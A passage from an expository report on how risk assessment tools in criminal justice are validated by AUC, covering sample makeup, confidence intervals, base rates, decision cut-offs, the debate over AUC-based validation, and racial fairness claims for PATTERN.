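Imperfect records lower the limit further. A tool might correctly pick out in advance the 40 people in a group of 100 who will commit a new crime. If the police catch only 20 of them, and which 20 is a matter of luck, the other 20 count as non-reoffenders and the tool's measured AUC falls to .875. Ogonah and colleagues describe a related difficulty. When staff respond to a high score with closer supervision and the patient stays out of trouble, researchers can't tell whether the tool was wrong or the supervision worked.

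This is a reason not to hold risk tools to grades made for diagnostic tests. Ogonah and colleagues also warn against simple comparisons with cancer or heart medicine, but their reason is that the predictors and outcomes differ. Medicine also makes forecasts, and they face the same kind of limit. The suicide-attempt model in the previous section had an AUC of .71, the same as a good criminal justice tool.

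### How close the tools are to the limit

Defenders of the tools could justify calling an AUC near .70 "good" if the best possible AUC were also near .70. Nobody can observe true risks, so nobody can check whether it is.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the tools already capturing most of what the questions they ask can reveal. A formula with two features predicted nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, and the ten history items of the HCR-20 did about as well as all 20. Asking more questions of the same sort seems to add little.

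Other evidence suggests that there is still room for improvement. In Lin and colleagues' larger set of cases, their model, which used the LSI-R's ten factors plus age and sex, put 80% of the reoffenders in the riskier half, compared with 74% for the LSI-R. The LSI-R therefore did not use all the predictive information in its own questions. PATTERN's AUCs of .745 and above also show that .70 is not a general limit, although federal prisoners may be easier to rank.

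Good calibration does not show that a tool has reached the best possible AUC either. Suppose the 100 people in the example's high group are two sets of 50, one with a true risk of 90% and the other with 30%. The group's overall reoffending rate is still 60%, so the tool's calibration looks perfect and its AUC is still .685. But a tool that could tell the two sets apart would reach .74. A study that finds an AUC of .70 therefore shows only that the best possible AUC for that group is about .70 or higher.

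The highest possible AUC also depends on what information a court can and will collect. A person's true risk given their age and record can differ from their true risk given their phone messages and bank statements. Courts have good reasons not to collect everything, so their tools may come close to the best AUC possible with the information allowed, even though more information might make a higher one possible.

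### Whether the best available is good enough

Even if the tools had reached the highest AUC possible with the available information, they would not necessarily be "good". The best possible tool for predicting a fair coin has an AUC of .5, which is no better than chance. Being close to the limit means that the developers have done their job well, but how useful the predictions are depends on how high the limit is. A low limit means that the future is hard to predict from the available information.

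In the three-group example, where we assume the tool is perfect, a court that jailed the high group would hold 100 people, 40 of whom would not have reoffended. The impossibility of a better tool doesn't help those 40 and, if anything, weakens the case for jailing them, because the court can't defend the error by saying that research will fix it.

The best reply is that courts have to decide anyway. Releasing someone is also a decision that can lead to people being harmed, and a judge who gives up the tool falls back on a method that Viljoen and colleagues found less accurate. This argument is strong when the law already requires a judgment about risk and the only question is how to make it. A county choosing which defendants get help with transport to court should use the better ranking, even if its AUC is only .65.

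The reply is weaker when the question is whether to detain people on a prediction at all. A legislature can limit detention to a few serious charges, or require more than a risk score, so the choice is no longer between a tool and unaided judgment. Ogonah and colleagues make a similar distinction for psychiatric hospitals. They found that the tools do better than chance and accept that they can support clinicians, but they advise against using them to decide how long a patient stays unless validation studies have shown high sensitivity, or to plan discharge unless studies have shown high specificity (a low false positive rate). Most of the studies they reviewed reported neither figure.

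## Why the same instrument earns different grades in different studies

An instrument's AUC varies from study to study, so its grade does too. Fazel and colleagues' *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* reports AUCs from .58 to .69 in six large independent studies of the LSI-R. On the corrections scale, the same questionnaire was "fair" in some studies and "good" in others. An AUC depends on who is in the study, how researchers group the scores, which outcome they count and how long they follow people. In a small study, chance alone can move it across two grade boundaries.

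### Who is in the sample

The three-group tool from the first section has an AUC of .685, which is "good". A study in a prison might include nobody from the tool's low group. That leaves 100 people with a 40% risk and 100 with a 60% risk. If those shares reoffend, there are 100 reoffenders, 100 non-reoffenders and 10,000 pairs. The tool ranks 3,600 pairs correctly and 1,600 wrongly, and the other 4,800 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = .60, or "fair", although every risk estimate is still exactly right.

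Leaving out a different group changes the result again.

| Groups in the study | Share who reoffend | AUC | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | 40% | .685 | Good |
| Medium and high | 50% | .60 | Fair |
| Low and medium | 30% | .62 | Fair |
| Low and high | 40% | .71 | Good or excellent |

The situation in the third row could easily arise at the bail stage, because a pretrial agency can follow up only the defendants whom the court releases. The AUC that the agency measures will fall as judges follow the tool more closely, and it will be .62 if they detain everyone in the high group.

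Howard (2017), in *The Effect of Sample Heterogeneity and Risk Categorization*, measured how the makeup of a sample affects AUC, using the risk scores of 224,771 people convicted in England and Wales. Differences in makeup between subgroups made the performance of two tools vary by 10% to 20% over chance. If those percentages apply to the part of the AUC above .5, an AUC of .70 would move by .02 to .04. AUCs were higher for groups of women, whose scores varied a lot, and lower for samples that Howard restricted to certain offences or sentences.

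Later figures from the same country fit this pattern. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, checked the government's tools on 81,258 people who began community supervision in the second half of 2018. They used the C-index, a version of the AUC that can handle people who leave the study early, for instance because a court imprisons them for something else. OGRS3, which predicts any reoffending from facts such as age, sex and criminal record, scored .736 overall, .773 for women and .677 for people aged 18 to 20. It scored .711 among the 44,684 people whom probation staff had fully assessed. Staff are more likely to fully assess people with long or serious records, so that group probably includes fewer low-risk people.

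On the corrections scale, OGRS3 is "excellent" for women and "good" for young adults. That doesn't show that it estimates women's risk better, because the highest possible AUC depends on how much people's true risks differ, as the previous section explained. The Ministry of Justice's technical appendix, *Revalidation* (2024), applies this to subgroups and gives age as an example. Young adults are all about the same age, so a tool that relies on age can't separate them as well.

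How an agency should respond to a low AUC also depends on its cause. The appendix suggests that if a tool ranks people with learning disabilities poorly, officers might rely more on professional judgment in decisions about them. That makes sense if the tool misjudges their risk, but if the AUC is low because their risks are all similar, officers will also find them hard to tell apart.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by simulation, and Howard used artificial reoffending data to do this. In outline, they treat each person's predicted risk as correct, have a computer draw a random outcome with that probability, and calculate the AUC from the simulated outcomes. The result is the AUC the tool would have in that group if its estimates were right. For a prison study of the three-group tool, this benchmark would be .60, so a measured .60 would be no cause for concern.

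Medical researchers call this problem "case-mix". Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) take its effect on the AUC as established and study another cause of variation, the correlation among a model's predictors. Criminal justice reviews rarely adjust for case-mix. Fazel and colleagues found that most studies using pre-sentence data reported AUCs of .70 or higher. That might be because courts had not yet sorted the people assessed into prison and probation, though the studies could also differ in other ways.

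### How many categories the scores go into

Howard also found that AUCs fall when an agency sorts scores into only a few categories, especially if the categories contain unequal numbers of people. In the bell-curve model from the section on Cohen's effect sizes, a tool with a d of .8 has an AUC of .71 when researchers use its exact scores. With three categories, divided at the two groups' average scores, the AUC is .69. With two categories, divided halfway between those averages, it is .66.

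An uneven split lowers the AUC more. Suppose the agency labels people high risk only if they score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average non-reoffender. If 40% of the group reoffend, the label covers about one person in seven. The AUC of this two-category version is .59, which is "fair", while the AUC of the exact scores was "excellent". Both figures are correct, one for the labels and the other for the scores.

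### What counts as reoffending, and for how long

For the same people, OGRS3 had an AUC of .736 when Craik and colleagues counted any new offence that led to a conviction or caution, and .704 when they counted only violent ones. OGRS4/V, which was built to predict violence, had an AUC of .742 for violence but .677 for "serious reoffending", a category that combines the most serious violence with sexual offences.

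The contrast was greatest among people aged 60 and over, for whom OGRS4/V had an AUC of .843 for violence, which could fairly be called "excellent", and .475 for serious reoffending, which is slightly worse than chance. Most of the serious reoffending in this age group was sexual, which the tool was never meant to predict. The .475 is also very rough, because only about 21 people in the group committed a serious reoffence.

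The length of the follow-up can change the AUC even if nobody's rank changes. Suppose the three-group tool's risks of 20%, 40% and 60% are for one year, and that people who get through the year without reoffending face the same risk in the next. After two years, 36%, 64% and 84% will have reoffended, which raises the AUC from .685 to .72 and the grade from "good" to "excellent". After only six months, the AUC would have been .66.

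Real follow-ups are less tidy, because risk tends to fall the longer a person stays out of trouble. But the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed followed people for between 12 months and 10 years, and some counted arrests while others counted convictions. When a study reported several follow-up periods, the reviewers used the one closest to five years, which reduced the differences in follow-up length but did not remove them.

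The AUC also depends on when follow-up starts. Craik and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second group, everyone under community supervision on 30 June 2018, many of whom had already spent months there without reoffending. OGRS3 ignores this offence-free time, and it ranked people less well the more of it they had. OGP2, a newer tool that takes it into account, held steady or improved.

### Who scores the tool

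Most tools depend on somebody reading a file or interviewing a person. When raters disagree, they add noise to the scores, which pulls the AUC toward .5. In the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, agreement between raters mostly ran from .70 to .90, where 1 is perfect. Suppose that flawless scoring would give a d of .8 and an AUC of .71. The usual correction multiplies d by the square root of the agreement figure, so raters who agree at .90 would get an AUC of .70, and raters who agree at .70 would get .68. Both losses are small, but either would drop the tool below "excellent". If trained research assistants resemble the first group and busy probation officers the second, an agency should expect an AUC slightly below the published one.

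Scoring can also go wrong in ways that a study would never detect. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that faults in computer systems and human procedures gave tens of thousands of federal prisoners wrong PATTERN scores. Researchers who recalculate scores from clean records measure the tool as designed, which may differ from the tool as used in prisons.

Staff may then change the result. US federal probation officers, for example, can override the risk category that the PCRA assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that these changes did not improve prediction. A study of the PCRA's own categories therefore tests something different from a study of the categories officers end up using.

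### Who writes the study

A 2013 meta-analysis looked for an "authorship effect", meaning better results when a tool's designers test it themselves. It covered nine common tools, 83 studies, 104 samples and 30,165 people. A designer was among the authors for 12 of the samples.

The meta-analysis used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags a reoffender by the odds that it flags a non-reoffender. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. A rough conversion through Cohen's d gives AUCs of about .76 and .67, so the same set of tools would be graded "excellent" in the designers' studies and "good" in the independent ones.

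The finding is less solid than those figures suggest:

- The effect appeared when the analysts counted people rated moderate risk as flagged. When they counted only people rated high risk, it was no longer statistically significant.
- After they allowed for the type of offence and for the age and ethnic makeup of the samples, it was borderline.
- It showed up in journal articles but not in theses, government reports and conference papers, which suggests that part of it may come from what gets published.

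An earlier review of three tools had found better results in studies by the tools' designers. The designers of two of those tools, including Rice and Harris of the conversion table, then reanalyzed the evidence with unpublished studies added. They found similar AUCs in designers' studies and other studies, but did not test the difference statistically.

Bias is only one possible reason designers report higher AUCs for their own tools. They may also train raters more carefully, test a tool on people like those they built it for, or leave disappointing results unpublished. If careful training is the main reason, the designers' AUC is genuine, but an agency without that training shouldn't expect to match it. The meta-analysis found no sign that training or the raters' profession explained the gap, but nearly half the samples lacked information about who did the scoring.

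In 25 of the 83 studies, a designer or translator of the tool was an author, and none of the 25 included a statement of that conflict of interest. Designers do sometimes publish unfavourable results, though. Howard, who wrote the papers behind several of the British tools, co-wrote the 2024 revalidation, which found that both tools for predicting sexual reoffending underestimated it badly.

### What chance can do to a grade

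Even if two studies matched in all these respects, they would get different AUCs because they follow different people. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error, which measures how much an AUC varies from sample to sample:

SE = √[ (A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (m × n) ]

Here A is the AUC, m is the number of reoffenders and n is the number of non-reoffenders. Q₁ is the chance that two random reoffenders both outrank one random non-reoffender, and Q₂ is the chance that one random reoffender outranks two random non-reoffenders. Hanley and McNeil showed that Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) are good approximations for score distributions of many shapes.

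Take a study of 300 people, 90 of whom reoffend, with an AUC of .68.

1. Q₁ is .68 / 1.32 = .515, and Q₂ is .925 / 1.68 = .550. A² is .462.
2. The three terms in the numerator are .22, 89 × .053 = 4.7 and 209 × .088 = 18.4, which add up to 23.3.
3. Dividing by 90 × 210 = 18,900 gives .00123, and the square root of that is .035.

The 95% confidence interval is .68 plus or minus 1.96 × .035, or .61 to .75, which includes values graded "fair", "good" and "excellent". If a report gives only the grade "good", readers can't tell that the study's data are also consistent with "fair" and "excellent".

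The Q terms are there because the pairs overlap. The study has 18,900 pairs but only 300 people, and if a single reoffender happens to have a very low score, up to 210 pairs come out wrong at once. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of .003, about a tenth of the real one. (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reprint the formula with the number of reoffenders in both places where m and n should appear. Their version gives .026, which is too small.)

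When reoffending is rare, the precision of the AUC depends more on the number of reoffenders than on the total sample size. If only 15 of the 300 people reoffend, the confidence interval runs from .53 to .83 and includes values in all four grades. Craik and colleagues studied 5,921 men with a history of sexual offending, but only about 2% committed another contact sexual offence within two years. OSP/C, the tool for predicting those offences, had an AUC of .676, with a margin of roughly .05 either way. An earlier study had reported .763 for a slightly different version of the score.

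OSP/C's AUC varied widely across Craik and colleagues' smaller subgroups. It was .365 for men aged 18 to 20, of whom ten out of 190 reoffended, and .930 for men with no recorded ethnicity, of whom two out of 175 did. If a third man in the second group had reoffended, and he had the lowest OSP/C score, the .930 would have dropped to about .62. Craik and colleagues warn readers to treat such figures with caution.

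Most local studies have too few people to tell two tools apart. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of .70 and .75 requires 652 reoffenders and 652 non-reoffenders for each tool, or fewer if both tools score the same people.

According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, researchers in the 1980s often compared AUCs with statistical tests of this kind, but the habit faded as the AUC became a general-purpose score for models. Many of the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed gave no confidence interval, so the reviewers estimated the missing ones from the numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

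### How far pooling and local validation help

Grading a tool on many pooled studies instead of one small study reduces the effect of chance, and leaving out the designers' own studies deals with the authorship effect. But even the pooled intervals in the previous section cross a grade boundary, at .60 to .68 for the LSI-R and .60 to .73 for the Static-99.

Those intervals also describe the average AUC across studies, but a county wants to know the AUC for its own defendants. The individual LSI-R results ranged from .58 to .69, which is wider than the pooled interval. More studies would make the estimate of the average more precise without narrowing that range. Because outcomes and follow-up periods varied so much, Fazel and colleagues used the median and the middle half of the results as their main analysis and pooling as a secondary one.

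A county that validates a tool on its own people, using its own staff's scores and the outcome it cares about, no longer has to guess whether a result from elsewhere will apply. If the sample is very large, chance also has little effect on the AUC. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of OGRS3's AUC among all 81,258 people is about .002, so its drop from .736 to .711 among the fully assessed was too large to be due to chance.

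Most counties are much smaller. A study needs roughly 1,200 people, if 30% of them reoffend, to fit a 95% interval inside the "good" band, and its AUC must fall in the middle of the band. A pretrial agency also lacks outcomes for the people its courts detain. Validation is slow too. Craik and colleagues followed people who started supervision in 2018 for two years, allowed about two more for convictions to reach the records, and published in 2024. The mix of people under supervision could have changed by then.

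Local validation works best for choosing between tools, because an agency can score the same people with both. Among people who had both scores, OGP2 was slightly ahead of OGRS3, with an AUC of .717 against .711. OGRS3 has the higher published AUC, .736, but that figure covers everyone under supervision, while OGP2's .717 covers only those who had the full assessment it needs. The Ministry of Justice starts "good" at .714, so the .006 gap makes OGP2 "good" and OGRS3 "acceptable".

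## What an "excellent" AUC means for the people a tool flags

A county whose tool has an AUC of .71 can call it "excellent" on the corrections scale without knowing what share of the people it flags will reoffend. At the same AUC and decision cut-off, that share could be 71% or 21%, depending on the base rate of reoffending. Whoever sets the decision cut-off also decides how many wrong flags to accept for each reoffender caught. Researchers disagree about whether validating tools by AUC hides that decision from the people who ought to make it.

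### An "excellent" tool applied to 1,000 people

An AUC of .71 corresponds to a Cohen's d of .8 in the bell-curve model. Suppose a court sets the cut-off so that the tool flags 20% of non-reoffenders. The cut-off is then .84 standard deviations above the average non-reoffender's score and .04 above the average reoffender's, so the tool flags 48% of reoffenders.

If 100 people in a group of 1,000 reoffend, the tool flags 48 of them and 180 of the other 900. Only 48 of the 228 people it flags, or 21%, reoffend. The table shows this calculation for other base rates, with the same tool and cut-off.

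| Base rate | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 242 | 100 | 71% | 258 |
| 20% | 97 | 160 | 38% | 103 |
| 10% | 48 | 180 | 21% | 52 |
| 3% | 15 | 194 | 7% | 15 |

With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the people flagged reoffend, but the court catches fewer reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, a court that flags 5% of non-reoffenders catches 20 of the 100 reoffenders and flags 45 other people. If it flags 1% of non-reoffenders, it catches 6 and flags 9 others. For half the flagged people to be reoffenders, the court would have to set the cut-off so high that it caught only about two of the 100.

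About 93% of the people below the cut-off don't reoffend, compared with 90% of the whole group. An agency could present the 93% as high accuracy in identifying low-risk people, but most of it comes from the low rate of reoffending in the group.

### What happened to flagged people in real studies

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of 73 samples covering 24,827 people. It included only studies that reported how many people in each risk group offended, so that it could calculate predictive values as well as AUCs. According to the National Elf Service's summary of the review, *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, 23% of the people whom sexual-offending tools rated at moderate or high risk went on to offend sexually, so these tools wrongly flagged more than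 three people for each one they flagged correctly. Of the people flagged by tools that predict any offence, 52% went on to offend.

The reviewers concluded that the tools seem to identify low-risk people very accurately, but that the evidence doesn't support detaining, sentencing or releasing anyone on a score alone. They thought the tools could be used to sort groups roughly but not to decide individual cases safely, according to a second National Elf Service summary. A year later, one of the reviewers, Jay Singh, co-wrote the review that introduced the "excellent" grade.

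The US Justice Department publishes unusually full figures for PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It was the latest revalidation as of January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

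The men's violence scale had an AUC of .770 over three years. The institute calls any AUC of .714 or more strong, and .770 is "excellent" on the corrections scale. The table shows the institute's head counts, added up for each risk level.

| Risk level for violence | Men | Rearrested for violence within three years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5,456 | 83 | 1.5% |
| Low | 13,662 | 1,403 | 10.3% |
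| Medium | 5,880 | 1,241 | 21.1% |
| High | 10,138 | 3,928 | 38.7% |
| All men | 35,136 | 6,655 | 18.9% |

The scale clearly sorts people, since men in the top group were about 25 times as likely to be rearrested for violence as men in the bottom group. Still, 6,210 of the 10,138 men rated high risk had no such arrest. Some of the 6,210 were probably arrested for something else, because 90% of the men rated medium or high on the violence scale were also rated medium or high on PATTERN's scale for any reoffending.

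That general scale had almost the same AUC for the same men, .775. But 46.8% of the men reoffended in some way, while 18.9% reoffended violently, and 77.5% of those rated high risk on the general scale reoffended. A judge who saw only the two AUCs could not tell that a "high risk" label on the general scale was right twice as often as one on the violence scale. The share of high-risk men who reoffend also depends on the length of follow-up. After one year, the violence scale's AUC was .767, but police had rearrested only 17.4% of the high-risk men for violence.

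The women's violence scale had an AUC of .745, which is also "excellent". Of the 389 women it rated medium or high, police rearrested 69 for violence. They also rearrested 216 women for violence whom the scale had rated minimum or low, so it missed about three quarters of those rearrested.

A PATTERN rating affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit toward earlier release for every 30 days in which they meet the conditions. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn 15, or about 60 extra days a year. According to GAO, people rated medium or high must also petition the warden to have any credits applied. Nobody in the table lost credits this way, because the rule took effect in 2020 and the researchers scored these men afterwards. Many of the men would not have been eligible anyway, but the table gives a reasonable idea of how often a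 medium or high rating is wrong.

### The cost of errors behind a cut-off

Every decision cut-off implies a view about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody intended it. The person who scores exactly at the cut-off in the 1,000-person example, where the base rate is 10%, illustrates this.

1. In the bell-curve model, that score is 1.42 times as common among reoffenders as among non-reoffenders.
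2. There are nine non-reoffenders for every reoffender, so the odds that this person reoffends are 1.42 to 9, which is a risk of 13.7%.
3. The court flags this person but not someone who scores slightly lower. That makes sense only if it regards a 13.7% chance of missing a reoffender as about as bad as an 86.3% chance of flagging someone wrongly. It is treating a miss as 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

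At a base rate of 50%, the person at the cut-off has a 58.7% risk of reoffending, so using the same cut-off means treating a false alarm as 1.4 times as bad as a miss. A county that copies another county's cut-off could therefore reverse its own priorities without noticing. At a base rate of 10%, a court that thought the two errors equally bad would flag fewer than two people in 1,000 with this "excellent" tool.

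Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues express the same point as a formula. The total cost of a cut-off is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. The best cut-off is the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals

(non-reoffenders × cost of a false alarm) / (reoffenders × cost of a miss)

(They print the numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders the wrong way round. By their version, the court in the example would be treating a false alarm as 13 times as bad as a miss.)

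The men's violence scale shows how much the choice matters. The next table gives the weighted total of errors for three policies, counting each false alarm as 1. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

| Cost of a miss | Flag nobody | Flag high risk | Flag medium and high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | **6,655** | 8,937 | 12,335 |
| 3 times a false alarm | 19,965 | **14,391** | 15,307 |
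| 5 times a false alarm | 33,275 | 19,845 | **18,279** |

The AUC is .770 in every cell, but the best policy changes from ignoring the tool to flagging almost half the men. The federal rule, which treats medium and high risk alike, makes sense only if missing a violent reoffender is at least 3.7 times as bad as a wrong flag. Many people would accept that ratio, but the officials who set the cut-offs don't seem to have started from one. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the Justice Department used the base rate of reoffending to set the first cut-offs and has changed them several times since, partly to reduce racial disparities.

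The formula and the table both make flagging look better than it is, so 3.7 is a minimum. They count no downside to a correct flag, although keeping a future reoffender in prison costs money and takes time from that person's life. They also assume that a flag prevents the offence, whereas a PATTERN rating at most delays someone's release.

### Two tools with the same AUC

Two tools can have the same AUC and still perform very differently at the cut-off a court uses. Tool A is the standard bell-curve tool from the earlier example. Tool B has the same AUC of .71, but its reoffenders' scores spread one and a half times as widely as its non-reoffenders' scores, so it gives some reoffenders extremely high scores and others very low ones. The table shows how many reoffenders each tool flags in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom reoffend.

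| Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders caught by tool A | Reoffenders caught by tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (5%) | 20 | 34 |
| 180 (20%) | 48 | 55 |
| 450 (50%) | 79 | 75 |
| 720 (80%) | 95 | 89 |

A court that wants to detain a few very dangerous people would do better with tool B, which flags 34 reoffenders with the same 45 false alarms. A court that wants to release the safest people without conditions would do better with tool A. In the bottom row, each tool clears 180 people who won't reoffend, but tool A also clears 5 who will, compared with 11 for tool B. The AUC doesn't show which tool suits either court, because it averages over all cut-offs, including many that neither court would consider.

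A tool with a lower AUC can even classify more people correctly than one with a higher AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give two examples with ten people each. In the first section's example, the lower-AUC tool's advantage disappears if the other tool's cut-off moves by two places, because both then get 80% right. In the second example, the advantage remains even with the best possible cut-off for each tool, as the one with an AUC of .88 gets 80% right and the one with an AUC of .84 gets 90% right.

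### Whether AUC-based validation hides a policy choice

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues build on these points to argue more broadly that agencies pick a tool by its AUC and set the cut-offs afterwards, which makes a decision that belongs to policymakers look like a technical matter. Three of the five authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has criticized PATTERN. Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* that the problems are real but that the AUC doesn't cause them. They build predictive models for education, and two of them have worked on large commercial projects, as they disclose.

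The critics say agencies treat the AUC as if it measured how often a tool is right. Baker and colleagues agree that it doesn't, but point out that officials often use "accuracy" loosely, to mean how well a tool works. They also object to judging the AUC by the share of correct predictions, as the critics do. That share weighs both kinds of error equally and depends heavily on the base rate. The men's violence scale supports their objection. If a high rating counts as a prediction of violence, the scale is wrong about 25% of the men, while predicting that no one would be violent is wrong about only 19%. The scale does worse by that standard even though it separates men with a 1.5% rate of violent rearrest from men with a 38.7% rate. Replacing the AUC with the share of correct predictions would therefore be a mistake.

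The critics also call the AUC a noisy guide to a tool's error rate, especially when the outcome is rare. They estimate an error rate of around 7.5% for PATTERN's violence scale, which has an AUC of .77 to .78 and a base rate of 15%. But as prisons use the tool, its error rate must be above 15%. Flagging nobody would give an error rate of 15%, and flagging the men rated high risk adds more errors than it removes, because only 35% of them were rearrested or returned to custody, according to the critics' own footnote. The mistake comes from a formula that gives the average AUC for a given error rate, assuming all errors are equally likely. The formula can't be used in reverse to find a particular tool's error rate.

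Baker and colleagues don't mention this mistake. They reply that rare outcomes make every measure less certain, and that the AUC is affected less than most. Their claim that accuracy has no simple formula for its margin of error is less convincing, because the share of correct predictions is an ordinary proportion. For 70% correct among 1,000 people, the usual formula gives a margin of about 3 percentage points. The confidence intervals in the previous section show that AUCs can be noisy, but that is a reason to report the interval rather than to drop the AUC.

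The critics' strongest argument is that the AUC doesn't account for the harm that errors do. Baker and colleagues accept that some cut-offs matter more than others and suggest the partial AUC, which measures the area under only the relevant part of the curve. Across cut-offs that flag up to 20% of non-reoffenders, tool A catches 30% of reoffenders on average and tool B 41%, a difference that appears in the partial AUC but not in the full AUC. The partial AUC is a better measure for a court that knows which errors it can tolerate, but somebody still has to choose the 20% limit.

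Baker and colleagues also defend looking beyond a single cut-off. Many tools inform people who may act at several levels of risk, and a tool that works well over a range of cut-offs is more likely to keep working when the population changes. The Justice Department, for example, has moved PATTERN's cut-offs several times, and a tool chosen for its performance at the original ones might have been a poor choice for the later ones.

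The critics are also right that the AUC ignores calibration, but most common measures, including accuracy, ignore it too. Baker and colleagues recommend adding a measure of calibration, and nothing in the critics' paper is a reason not to.

The critics conclude that relying on the AUC hides policy choices. Baker and colleagues say that careless use of any single measure would do the same. They note that a team the critics accuse of comparing models by AUC alone had looked at nine measures. They also argue that choosing the best of several tools requires one number to rank them by. But the total cost in the PATTERN table is also one number, and calculating it requires stating how bad a miss is. Calculating the AUC or accuracy does not, though accuracy implicitly treats the two errors as equal. The critics are therefore right about the danger but wrong to single out the AUC.

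How far a choice is hidden also depends on what else an agency publishes. The Justice Department relied on the AUC as its main measure when it introduced PATTERN in 2019. By 2021 it had acknowledged that the AUC does not measure the accuracy of the high-risk label, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues themselves report, and its latest revalidation gives predictive values and full head counts. Readers can work out the 3.7 ratio from those figures, but not from a validation report that gives only "good" or "excellent". The criticism therefore fits such reports much better than today's PATTERN.

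Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object to absolute labels for AUC values, and Baker and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also see "no good justification" for fixing in advance a value that is good enough everywhere. They doubt that the practice is common, because Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name only one report that uses such a value. That may be true in education, but in American corrections dozens of validation results are graded with fixed cut-offs, and it is hard to read "excellent" at .71 as anything other than "good enough".

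Baker and colleagues are also wrong to suggest that the critics want to abolish the AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that using it is "not inherently bad" and that the right measures for a task may or may not include it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since both groups recommend several measures, chosen to suit the intended use.

### Offering help and taking away liberty

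How a tool is used matters because it can make sense to offer help to the people it flags even when it would not make sense to jail them. Suppose a pretrial agency has 1,000 defendants, 100 of whom will reoffend, and 100 places in a support program. It gives the places to the defendants with the highest scores. The table uses the bell-curve model to show who gets them.

| AUC of the tool | Reoffenders among the 100 | Others among the 100 |
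|---|---|---|
| .50 (random choice) | 10 | 90 |
| .60 | 17 | 83 |
| .71 | 27 | 73 |
| .87 | 50 | 50 |
| .97 | 75 | 25 |

With an AUC of .71, the program reaches nearly three times as many future reoffenders as it would with a lottery. Even a tool with an AUC of .60, which is "poor" by the 2013 textbook bands, does better than a lottery. The 73 people who didn't need the place have lost some time at most, and some may benefit anyway. For this purpose, the agency only needs to know that the tool ranks people better than the alternative, and the AUC is a reasonable guide to that.

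If a court jails the same 100 people, 73 of them lose their liberty for offences they would not have committed. Ranking people better than the alternative isn't enough to justify jailing them. The tool would need an AUC of .87 for even half of the jailed group to be people who would reoffend, well above what large independent studies have found for sentencing tools.

A supporter of detention could reply that some offences are bad enough to justify 73 wrong decisions to prevent 27 offences. That is a legitimate position that no statistic can refute. But the worst offences are the rarest. If only 1% of the 1,000 people would commit the offence, the top-scoring 100 would include about three of the ten future offenders and 97 other people. So false alarms would be most common for the offences where the argument for accepting them is strongest.

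Tools used to offer help can also harm the people they flag. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe a warning system that Wisconsin schools use to predict which students will drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found that the system predicted accurately but had no effect on graduation rates, and reporters found that its "high-risk" labels stigmatized students. Baker and colleagues blame the intervention rather than the measure, which seems right, because a tool with a high AUC can direct help to the people most likely to need it but can't make the help work.

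A medium or high PATTERN rating doesn't put anyone in prison, but it can keep someone there for months longer. The rating can also change. About a quarter of the men assessed more than once had moved to a lower violence risk level by their last assessment. A wrong rating therefore does less harm than a wrong decision to detain, but far more than an unneeded place in a program.

The same scale is much more reliable when a prison uses it to release the lowest-scoring people early, because it makes the fewest mistakes about them. Of the 5,456 men rated minimum risk for violence, 83 (1.5%) were rearrested for it within three years. When an outcome is rare, a tool that ranks people well but imperfectly can find a group whose risk is close to zero, but seldom one whose risk is close to 100%.

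## Equal AUCs across racial groups as evidence of fair treatment

Similar AUCs across racial groups mean that a risk assessment tool ranks people about equally well within each group. The tool can still overestimate one group's risk or wrongly flag its members twice as often. Agencies that cite similar AUCs to answer charges of racial bias are therefore wrong to conclude that the tool treats the groups alike. Federal reviews later found both problems in PATTERN, the prison tool that the Justice Department had called neutral because of its AUCs.

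### The claims for PATTERN and COMPAS

In January 2020 the Department of Justice wrote that PATTERN "is a neutral assessment tool" and cited its "nearly equal scores" on the AUC as evidence. On the men's scale for any reoffending, the AUC was .81 for white men, .78 for Black men, .78 for Hispanic men and .83 for a category covering Asian and Native American men. On the violence scale, the figures for the same groups were .80, .75, .78 and .82. Women's AUCs ranged from .75 to .81.

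The department removed two items that might carry racial bias (age at first arrest and voluntary surrender), accepting a loss of about 1% in predictive accuracy. But the only evidence it gave for calling the tool "neutral" was its comparison of AUCs.

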